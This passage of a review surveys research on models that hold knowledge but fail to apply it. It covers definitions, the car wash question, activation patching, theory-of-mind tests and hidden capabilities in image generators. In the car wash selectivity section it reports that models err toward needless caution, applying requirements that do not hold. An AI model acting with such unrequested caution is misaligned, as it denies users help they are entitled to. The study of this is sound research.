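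The examples seem to have contributed little to the packet's success. In a separate test on 449 criteria, Spangher and colleagues added two positive and two negative examples to a definition. Only two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B, improved on average, by 0.006 bits, while random variation between runs could easily produce changes of about 0.05 bits. Around 40 criteria improved by more than that in each model, but only four did so in both, about as many as expected by chance. The packet probably did well because it combined a definition with an explanation. Examples may matter more when models don't already partly know the concept, or when there are more than four examples.

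One model family could understand a concept from its name while another needed the definition, and models did not learn names that were common in training text any earlier than rare ones. A definition effect, or the small gain from naming a theory of conversation, is therefore specific to one concept in one model, so finding that GPT-4o needs a definition of something is no evidence that Gemini does.

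For 65 of the criteria, no wording seemed to help. Most of these concerned identity and social groups, such as a comedian's voice, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 did not get past this limit either. The concepts do have meaning, since people agreed moderately or strongly on 76 per cent of the 37 for which Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement. A definition relies on knowledge the reader already has, so if models lack some of the social knowledge that people use here, a better definition won't make up for it.

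### Defining a concept but misapplying it

Models can often produce good definitions themselves, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this doesn't show they understand the concepts. They named the problem after Potemkin villages, impressive façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, recognised that it didn't.

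Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an examiner can rule out misunderstandings of a concept without testing every use of it, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They call a set of questions that does this a keystone. If f*(x) is the correct judgement of an example x and f(x) is the model's judgement, the model has Potemkin understanding when f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone but not for some x outside it. A test that works for people may not work for models if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do.

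The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, write new ones and edit existing ones. Among the concepts a model had defined correctly, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

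The classification figure is twice the models' actual error rate, which was about 28 per cent. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that a score of 1 would mean chance performance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this scaling and halves the figures for all three tasks. The post appears to overcorrect, because Mancoridis and colleagues state that they scaled only the classification values. If so, the models failed 40 per cent of the writing and editing tasks.

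A more serious objection in the post is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The paper has no human comparison group, so its claim that no person would show this pattern is an assumption. The post's author still suspects that people would fail less often than the models did. Some of the failures may also have little to do with the concept. Completing a rhyme requires knowing how words sound, and a bias may be hard for anyone to identify in the psychology examples, which came from 40 posts in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

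Mancoridis and colleagues also tested the models' consistency by having each one write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a fresh conversation which of the two it was. With the paper's scaling of the scores undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent. Every other model did so in less than 10 per cent, and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2 per cent. A model can be consistent and wrong. In a further test, models answered questions they had written themselves and then marked their own answers, and about 31 per cent of the marks were wrong. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, but some of these errors could be ordinary slips. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected the answer.

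In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), some later models show a similar gap when they act as competing firms in a simulated market where location matters. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in roughly 30 per cent of cases but carried it out in only 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 7 to 26 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. Newer models can also be unreliable at judging definitions. Most of the models that Ejaz and colleagues tested too readily rejected correct software definitions, but Claude Opus 4.6 often identified a problem with a definition and accepted it anyway.

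The ability to state a rule is still related to the ability to use it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) has models and people work out hidden rules in text games. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task. For people the correlation was 0.85, which suggests that how well someone states a rule is a better guide to how well they can use it for people than for models. This partly supplies the human comparison that the Potemkin paper lacks.

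### Getting the answers right but the rule wrong

Models can also perform a task better than their own explanations of it would allow. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, showed four models 100 or 200 labelled items and had them label new ones. Each item had seven or eight attributes, which could be low, medium or high, and a hidden rule determined the label. A rule might require that the second attribute is high and the fifth is not low. The researchers made sure that the examples left only one possible rule, so ambiguous evidence could not explain why a model stated a wrong one.

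The models labelled 67 to 83 per cent of new items correctly. When they then had to state the rule, their rules gave the right label for only 50 to 63 per cent of the same items, where guessing would give 50. Of the items a model had labelled correctly, its stated rule got 32 to 39 per cent wrong. No model ever picked out exactly the attributes that mattered, and most named nearly all of them.

Models that label new items correctly but can't state the rule may not know it. They could be comparing each item with similar examples. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle on which OpenAI's o3 succeeded without using the intended concept. The puzzle was about completing a shape to match a grey template, but o3 proposed deleting the most frequent colour, which happened to be grey in every example.

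Liu and colleagues then gave the models part of the answer by naming the relevant attributes and their permitted values. With this help, the models stated the whole rule in 81 to 100 per cent of cases for rules that join conditions with "and" or "or". But when the researchers added one wrong value for each relevant attribute, success on the "or" rules fell to between 0 and 38 per cent, even though the labelled examples still in the prompt contained enough information to correct the mistake. A slightly false description can evidently sharply reduce success, although GPT-4 had coped with slightly false definitions of words it already knew.

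Asking the models to reason step by step or revise their answers did not reliably close the gap, but training did. After fine-tuning on both tasks, the small model Qwen2.5-7B stated the rule correctly in 97 per cent of cases, up from zero, and labelled 98 per cent of new items correctly, up from 64 per cent. The improvement carried over to kinds of rules that weren't in the training examples. Training the model only to state rules made it just as good at stating them, but its labelling fell to chance.

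Reciting a definition is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the concept. When models get 94 per cent of definitions right, a correct definition is little help in identifying which concepts they can apply. Failing to give a definition is not strong evidence against an ability either, so a low recovered share R is not conclusive. It is safer to test whether the model can apply the concept to new examples and near misses, and to let it reason before it answers, since reasoning alone removed most of the gap in the family puzzles.

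## Facts a model holds but does not use until they are stated

A model can fail to use a fact much simpler than a definition. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

### The car wash question

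Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested which part of a prompt corrects this mistake. Jo changed the distance in the question to 100 metres and ran each of six prompts 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Added to the question | Answers recommending driving, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
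| The role and a four-step framework | 17 |
| The role, the framework and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

The framework, which comes from job interview advice, has the model set out the situation, the task, the action that achieves the task and the result. In all 17 correct answers with the role and the framework, the model described the task as something involving the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the 3 wrong answers, it described the task as getting the person there.

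The framework doesn't mention cars, so the missing fact must have come from the model. This is similar to asking the model to write its own definition, except that it writes down what the question requires instead of what a word means. The role alone made the answers slower to produce but no better, so a longer system prompt doesn't explain the gain. In *From Storage to Access* (2026), Ying, Yang and colleagues found a related effect with stored facts. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to write connecting facts that a question needed but its context left out. When an untrained copy received these facts, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 36.2 to 42.3 per cent, though the training may also have taught the first copy something new.

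Jo concludes that structured reasoning helps more than extra information, but the extra information was that the user's Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The prompt did not state that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so the model still had to work that out itself. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how models perform when a prompt states the requirement.

The experiment is also small. With 17 successes in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent, and repeating one question on one model can't show whether the framework helps with other questions. Jo did not include a question about the car wash for which walking is the right answer, so it is unclear whether the framework made the model better at working out what the task required or only more likely to say "drive".

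A follow-up question gives better evidence that the model already had the fact. After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Without the framework, the model then corrected itself in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. The question is leading, as Jo acknowledges, but it doesn't say that the car has to be at the car wash.

An instruction that works alone may fail in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the same framework on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials of a follow-up run. Jo then added the framework to the prompt of a working interview-coaching product, which has more than 60 lines. The model gave the right answer in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. In one reply, it recommended walking, then worked through the four steps and correctly identified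 that the car had to be there. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. This explanation fits that reply, but the long prompt differed in many other ways, and with one of the profiles the model never mentioned that the car had to be there.

### Four versions of each scenario

A test of whether models use such facts needs many scenarios and a version of each in which the fact doesn't matter. Li, Krishnan and Padman, whose filler results came up earlier, used 100 everyday scenarios in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, points to an option that a hidden requirement rules out. They wrote four versions of each:

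- the requirement applies, but the prompt only implies it;
- the scenario changes so that the requirement no longer applies;
- the requirement applies and one added sentence states it;
- the requirement applies and a neutral sentence of similar length takes the place of the statement.

They ran every version eight or ten times on each of 14 models and had another model, Qwen3-32B, mark the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the gain, in percentage points, from stating the requirement instead of adding neutral filler.

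| Model | Implied | Removed | Stated | Filler | Gain over filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Scout | 79.2 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 63.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.1 | 76.6 | 93.2 | 66.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2 | 76.5 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 69.4 | 24.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 93.8 | 72.3 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.7 | 62.7 | 93.6 | 76.6 | 17.0 |
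| Grok 4.2 | 88.3 | 83.5 | 95.4 | 79.0 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 95.7 | 79.5 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4 | 65.4 | 92.9 | 80.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.5 | 69.0 | 96.9 | 85.1 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 95.6 | 85.3 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 | 77.9 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 2.1 |

Stating the requirement raised every model's score, by 2 to 29 points over prompts with filler sentences and by 0.3 to 18 points over the plain prompt. Li, Krishnan and Padman took the filler sentences from a general stock, so many were probably irrelevant to the scenario and probably distracted the models and inflated the gains over filler.

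An overlapping team later built a more careful version of the test in *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with filler written to suit each scenario. In one scenario, the stated requirement was that "the couch is far too heavy to carry", and the filler described the colour of the couch's cover. This filler changed scores by at most 2.3 points. Stating the requirement raised scores by 16 points for Llama-4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and at most 7 for the other seven models. Distracting filler probably accounted for much of the largest gains in the first test, although the scenarios and scoring also differed between the two tests.

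The gains that remain are good evidence of unused knowledge. Models already know that couches are heavy, so the added clause reminds them of this and shows that it matters here. It gives them no new information, unlike the definition of "Trademarks" in the distribution agreement, which they could not have known.

### How distance outweighs the requirement

Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much weight models give to a requirement that the prompt leaves unstated. They put the car wash question to seven open models at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

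s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

where a positive s favours walking. A fall of 1 in s multiplies the odds of driving by about 2.7. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if it is near and drive if it is far.

The car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee shop curve in all seven models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The models therefore took some account of the purpose of the trip, but at short distances the preference for walking was stronger. Six of them switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, whereas s would have been negative at every distance to the car wash if the requirement had decided the answer.

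The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving at 100 metres. Its preference on the car wash question also varied with distance, but it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small effect from the requirement to bring the car was enough to make it recommend driving. Testing the car wash question alone would have made it appear to be the only model that understood the problem.

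### Reading the requirement inside a model and moving it

Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for the requirement in the activations of two open models. They trained probes to distinguish scenarios that imply the requirement from versions without it, then tested the probes on scenarios held out of training. The best probe was right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS-20B.

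To test whether the models used this information, they copied activations between runs, a method called activation patching. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on the version that states the requirement, and save the activations at the last position of the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best.
2. Run it on the version that only implies the requirement, and record how much more probable the correct answer is than the tempting wrong one, as a difference of logarithms.
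3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the activations at the same place with the saved ones.
4. Compare the two differences.

In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the difference from 1.40 to 7.78, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by nearly 600. When the researchers patched the same activations into the version without the requirement, the difference fell only from 1.66 to 0.82. Since the patch had little effect on scenarios where the answer from the first run was wrong, it didn't simply carry that answer over. In GPT-OSS-20B, the failed patch slightly lowered the difference for the implied version, from 0.49 to 0.42, although stating the requirement in the prompt had helped this model about as much as it had helped Qwen3-14B.

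Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that these failures come from routing, where the model represents the requirement but doesn't pass it on to the decision. If so, GPT-OSS-20B resembles Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in which a signal of an injected thought faded before the output. The result for Qwen3-14B supports this reading, but it has two limits. The average difference was 1.40 before patching, so the model already tended to favour the correct answer, and the figures don't show how many wrong answers patching corrected.

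The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B holds the requirement without using it is weaker. The researchers patched only one layer at one position, so the information may have reached the decision by another path. The probe may also have picked up something simpler than the requirement. Li, Krishnan and Padman took their scenarios from a benchmark in which removing the requirement usually meant rewriting much of the text. When Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of that benchmark's pairs, only 4 were close enough in wording and length to count as minimal pairs, and a probe could exploit the differences in wording. The probe on GPT-OSS-20B was already right 82 per cent of the time at layer 2, which seems early for a model to have worked out what an everyday task requires.

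### When a higher score is a shifted bias

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested whether four instructions would help ten models notice requirements they overlooked: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, to break the goal into steps, and to imagine that the most prominent resource was missing. On average, accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points on the versions that implied the requirement, but it fell by 42 to 48 points on the versions without it. With these instructions, the models mentioned the requirement in 84 to 96 per cent of their answers, and the researchers argue that the models did so whether or not it applied.

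Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers ten questions about driving somewhere to have a car washed and ten about going to the same places to buy a gift card. Walking is the right answer to the gift card questions.

| Invented data | Says "drive" to wash the car (right) | Says "drive" to buy a gift card (wrong) | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.5 |
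| Prompt A | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Prompt B | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 |

Prompt A only makes the model say "drive" more often, while Prompt B makes it better at telling when the car is needed. A test with only the first kind of question would not show this difference, because both prompts raise that score from 60 to 90 per cent. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the difference in the last column selectivity. It is 1 for a model that follows the requirement whenever it applies and never otherwise, and 0 for a model that always says "drive".

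They also work out how far the one-sided test misleads. Let m be the share of real requirements that a model misses and c the share of questions on which it follows a requirement that doesn't apply. Its accuracy on the first kind of question is 1 − m, and its average accuracy over both kinds is ½[(1 − m) + (1 − c)]. The one-sided score is too high by

(1 − m) − ½[(1 − m) + (1 − c)] = ½(c − m).

For Prompt A, this is ½(0.4 − 0.1), or 15 percentage points.

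The warning is sound, but the fall of more than 40 points probably exaggerates the harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues built 100 new pairs that mostly differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp", and kept only those where human raters agreed that the change reverses the right choice. Models chose between two labelled options, and a simple program read the choice. In 12 comparisons, covering the first three instructions on four models, selectivity changed by between −5.6 and +4.1 points. Only the 4.1-point gain, for DeepSeek-R1, was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions caused a small harm of the kind described in the warning, with 4.9 points more needless caution and almost no gain where the requirement applied. The instruction to imagine a missing resource caused a large drop in one model, lowering DeepSeek-R1's selectivity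 from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Grading may explain much of the disagreement. Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers from their test. When the marking instructions mentioned the requirement, GPT-5.4 rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to versions in which the requirement no longer applied. When the instructions left it out, all 480 marks matched the choices the models had made. The earlier study used a judge model and took its grading prompt from a benchmark that gives its judge the requirement.

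The earlier study also suggests that something other than the models changed between runs. Li, Krishnan and Padman requested four different reasoning budgets from DeepSeek-R1, which has no such setting, so the requests should have had no effect. But its accuracy on the versions without the requirement was 17 to 20 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent in the main test. The same table lists an impossible accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6.

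Needless caution survives the better grading, at a lower level.

| Model | Follows the requirement when it applies (%) | Follows it when it does not apply (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 0.87 |

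The raters' answers also decided which pairs went into the test, so their score is somewhat inflated. All ten models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested erred more often by being needlessly cautious than by overlooking a requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the ten when the requirement applied but ranked fourth in selectivity.

Several capable models of mid-2026 still make the car wash mistake. When a scenario required an object to be at the destination, the ten models followed the requirement 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 followed it only 47 per cent of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average. Two of the ten, however, had almost perfect scores on every kind of requirement. The original question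 had spread widely online by then, so models may have learned its answer there.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

A model can also mention the relevant fact and then ignore it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 tasks that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each task includes numbers that could lead a model to calculate an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined the task in 54.8 per cent of cases, the highest rate, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5 per cent. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30 per cent.

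GLM-5.1 declined 27.1 per cent of the tasks. In another 44.0 per cent, it identified the problem but did the task anyway. Stating the fact in the prompt would add little in these cases, because the model's answer already contains it. The model may be treating the request as settled, or assuming that the user wants the calculation regardless. That would be a failure to object rather than a failure to recall what a slotted spoon is.

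The researchers then asked about the relevant facts without the surrounding task, and the models could often supply them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the failures come from elicitation rather than missing competence. But they describe this check as covering cases in which a model had recognised the problem and still complied, so it would be expected to know the fact. The check is much weaker evidence about cases in which the model raised no objection, which made up 31.1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

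The percentages also don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote tasks that a strong model had solved and kept the versions it failed. Every task is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would do well on this test, just as a model that always said "drive" would on the car wash test.

### Identifying a belief and applying it

Models show a similar gap when they reason about other people. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to people and to reason about what follows from them. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues separated two parts of this ability in *SimpleToM* (2024), a test with 1,147 very short stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

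- Belief: is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgement: she paid for them, so was that reasonable?

Mary can't see inside the can, so she doesn't know what is in it, she will probably pay, and paying is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers later added newer models, including GPT-5. For three models they also tested a reminder, which puts in the prompt the belief question and the model's own answer, followed by the behaviour or judgement question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

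| Model | Belief | Behaviour | Judgement | Behaviour with reminder | Judgement with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 82.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 | 89.5 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | not tested | not tested |
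| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | not tested | not tested |

The reminder raised accuracy on behaviour by about 30 points in all three models. It contained only the model's own answer to the belief question, although the question itself reveals which fact matters. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state changed accuracy by only −2 to +6 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it by 10 to 13 points in two models and slightly lowered it in the third. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake, without considering that the neighbour couldn't know about it.

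On the behaviour question, these models seem to have had the necessary knowledge but not used it. The judgement question is harder to interpret. A model that didn't understand it at all would score about 50 per cent, so Llama-3.1-405B's 10 per cent must come from a consistent way of answering. It may call the purchase a bad idea because the reader knows the crisps are mouldy, whatever Mary believes. If so, the reminder partly clarifies what "reasonable" means in the question. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three types of question more consistently than models do, so people evidently find the intended meaning more natural.

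SimpleToM also lacks paired stories in which the main character knows the hidden fact, so the right answer to the belief question is always "no". Llama-3.2-1B got 91.8 per cent of these questions right, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B got 62.1 per cent. The smaller model's score is more likely due to a habit of answering "no" than to a better grasp of what people know. The reminder could likewise make a model choose whichever action suits an unaware person, without further reasoning. A version in which Mary has opened the can and looked inside would show whether models can distinguish a character who knows the fact from one who doesn't.

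### Reminders, worked examples and training

In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß asked in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* whether this gap arises because models lack an ability or because they have it but don't use it. They compared the reminder with a worked example, an answered behaviour question from a similar kind of story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SimpleToM.

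| Model | Prompt | Belief | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked example | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reminder | 83.6 | 62.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Worked example | 81.2 | 60.5 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Plain | 100.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 |
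| GPT-OSS-20B | Reminder | 100.0 | 74.8 | 17.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Worked example | 100.0 | 73.4 | 26.8 |

The reminder more than doubled Llama's accuracy on behaviour questions and improved the other two models on both behaviour and judgement. The worked example helped about as much on behaviour but made Llama and Qwen worse at judgement, Qwen by nearly 29 points. The example may have taught the models only which kind of option to choose on behaviour questions, because a general ability to reason from Mary's point of view should have improved accuracy on both types of question.

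Saxena and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights on the answered question before each new one, then reset them afterwards. For Llama, this training alone raised accuracy on behaviour from 28.9 to 37.1 per cent. Training and the reminder together raised it to 69.7 per cent, 6.5 points more than the reminder alone. Most of the improvement therefore required no change to the model, which suggests that the ability was latent. As the researchers note, however, this kind of recovery doesn't prove that the model already had all the necessary knowledge.

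The size of the gap also depends on how researchers read a model's answers. Gu and colleagues had tested two of the same models on the judgement questions, with very different results. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.4 per cent in their tests and 74.0 per cent in those of Saxena and colleagues, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6 and 26.2 per cent. Gu and colleagues prompted the models for a letter, whereas Saxena and colleagues took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability, and this probably explains much of the discrepancy. Both methods show a gap between belief and behaviour, but a small model's judgement score can evidently move by 50 points without any change in the model.

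Stating the relevant beliefs helped much less on DynToM, a harder test in which models read five scenes about two people and answer questions about how their beliefs, feelings and intentions change. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct mental states for every scene. Qwen's accuracy rose from 35.7 to 42.2 per cent, Llama's from 19.7 to 22.0 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 13.0 to 14.5. Guessing would give about 14 per cent. The models still got most answers wrong with the table, so their difficulty lay mainly in combining the facts or in reading the table. Worked examples raised Llama's accuracy to 32.6 per cent, which shows that the failure was partly reversible.

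The three models in this study have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. The most recent frontier model in the SimpleToM results is GPT-5, from 2025. It predicted behaviour much less accurately than it identified beliefs, even though it reasoned before answering. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know whether they still show this gap.

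## How an ability can form in training before prompts can reach it: an image-generator experiment

In the tests with car washes and mouldy crisps, nobody knew exactly what the models had learned in training, so researchers had to infer an unused ability from how a reminder changed the answers. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, avoided this problem by generating the training data themselves. They trained small image generators on pictures of coloured circles and tested at intervals whether the models could draw a combination missing from the training pictures.

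The generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and, guided by a prompt, remove it step by step until a picture remains. In this experiment, the prompt was a short list of numbers giving the colour and size of the circle.

### Concept space and concept signal

Park and colleagues describe each picture by its position in a concept space, which has one axis for each independent property of the data. With two colours (red and blue) and two sizes (large and small), the four kinds of circle lie at the corners of a square. The models trained on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The test was to produce small blue circles, which a model can do only if it has learned colour and size as separate properties that it can combine. A separate classifier, which made no errors on held-out pictures, identified the colour and size of each output.

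The concept signal measures how much the picture changes when one concept changes. If G(z) is the picture produced from concept values z, the signal of concept i is

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|.

The researchers strengthened the colour signal by making the red and blue more different, and the size signal by making the circles differ more in size. When a model is trained to reproduce pictures, getting a property right helps more if that property changes the picture more. As expected, the models learned a concept in fewer training steps when its signal was stronger, and they learned the concept with the stronger signal first.

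Partly trained models that were asked for a small blue circle drew something close to a kind they had already seen. If size had the stronger signal, the circle was small but red, and if colour did, it was blue but large. Later in training, the outputs turned sharply towards the correct corner of the square. Park and colleagues reproduced these paths with equations in which the model's target moves from the familiar corner z̃ to the correct one ẑ around a time t̂:

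d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂))).

This describes the turn without explaining it, because the researchers set t̂ themselves.

### Interventions work before the plain prompt does

Park and colleagues suspected that the ability to combine the concepts forms at this turn. They trained five models from different random starting points and tested copies saved during training in three ways:

- The plain prompt gave the ordinary values for small and blue.
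- Overprompting used a more intense blue than any in the training data. With an ordinary blue of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in amounts of red, green and blue, the most extreme prompt was (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
- The latent intervention changed the vector h into which the network converts the prompt. The researchers replaced it with h′ = h + αh(blue) − βh(large), which works like a steering vector, and tried four values each for α and β.

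Both interventions produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000, when the turn occurred. With the plain prompt, some runs reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy at about step 8,000 and others never did. Park and colleagues therefore divide learning into two phases. The model first acquires an ability that only interventions can bring out, then learns to use it in response to the plain prompt. The second phase may take much longer or never happen.

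They suggest that the second phase mainly improves how the network converts the prompt into h. To test this, they took the part that does the conversion from the final model and put it into copies of the same model saved earlier in training. In some runs, these copies drew small blue circles from about the point in training when the interventions began to work, but in others they did not, so this explanation has only partial support.

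### Incomplete captions and women with hats

Real captions often leave out what seems obvious. People rarely write "red strawberry", and one image generator drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Park and colleagues imitated this by training models on images of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and varying how many of the red triangles' captions left out the colour. They then asked the models for a blue triangle. As more captions lacked the colour, the models learned more slowly and the triangles they drew shifted from blue to purple, then to red when no red triangle's caption gave the colour.

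They also trained models on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women with hats. After two million training steps, the plain prompt for a woman with a hat still mostly gave women without hats. The latent intervention did produce women with hats, and its accuracy rose at about step 500,000.

| Missing combination | Plain prompt | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue circle | Works from about step 8,000 in some runs, never in others | Works from about step 6,000 in all five runs |
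| Blue triangle, half of the red triangles' captions without colour | Fails in three of five runs after 2,000 steps | Reaches 100 per cent after about 1,000 steps |
| Woman with a hat | Fails after 2 million steps | Improves from about step 500,000 |

The triangle result comes from overprompting, which the researchers report only for models trained with half of the captions incomplete, so it doesn't show whether the ability still forms when the captions never mention the colour. A second test, on photographs with smiling women as the missing combination, gave a less clear result. The outputs made a similar turn, but the model had not fully learned the combination even after two million steps.

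### Does an intervention reveal an ability or create it?

The interventions might have created the small blue circles instead of revealing an ability to draw them. They pushed the model towards blue, and the latent intervention also pushed it away from large. Park and colleagues tried several intervention strengths and, for overprompting, reported the best score. That score could not be worse than the plain prompt's, because one of the five colours they tried was the ordinary blue.

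However, the same search failed before about step 6,000 and succeeded afterwards in every run, so something in the network must have changed. The interventions also added no information about the task, because the plain prompt already specified a small blue circle. In some runs the plain prompt later worked too, which suggests that the interventions had revealed an ability the model would soon use without them. There is no such confirmation for the photographs, because the plain prompt never produced women with hats.

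An intervention can also produce the right output by a route the network never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a tiny network that answers "A" if any of three units is active. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or second unit. The third computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄),

which is zero for every ordinary input. The researchers took the average difference between A and B inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and added it to two B inputs. One of them, (0, 0, 1, 0), became (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit then had the value 0.5, and the network answered "A" through that unit alone. The other B input also became an "A", but through the first unit, as an ordinary A input might. So the same intervention used an existing route in one case and opened a new one in the other.

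Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range in real models. This is often harmless, but they recommend measuring it and testing the intervention in other contexts. Park and colleagues report no such measurement, and one of their interventions, overprompting, goes outside the training range by design. Their most natural intervention was to swap in the part that converts the prompt, because the model itself would later produce the same output. That swap worked only in some runs.

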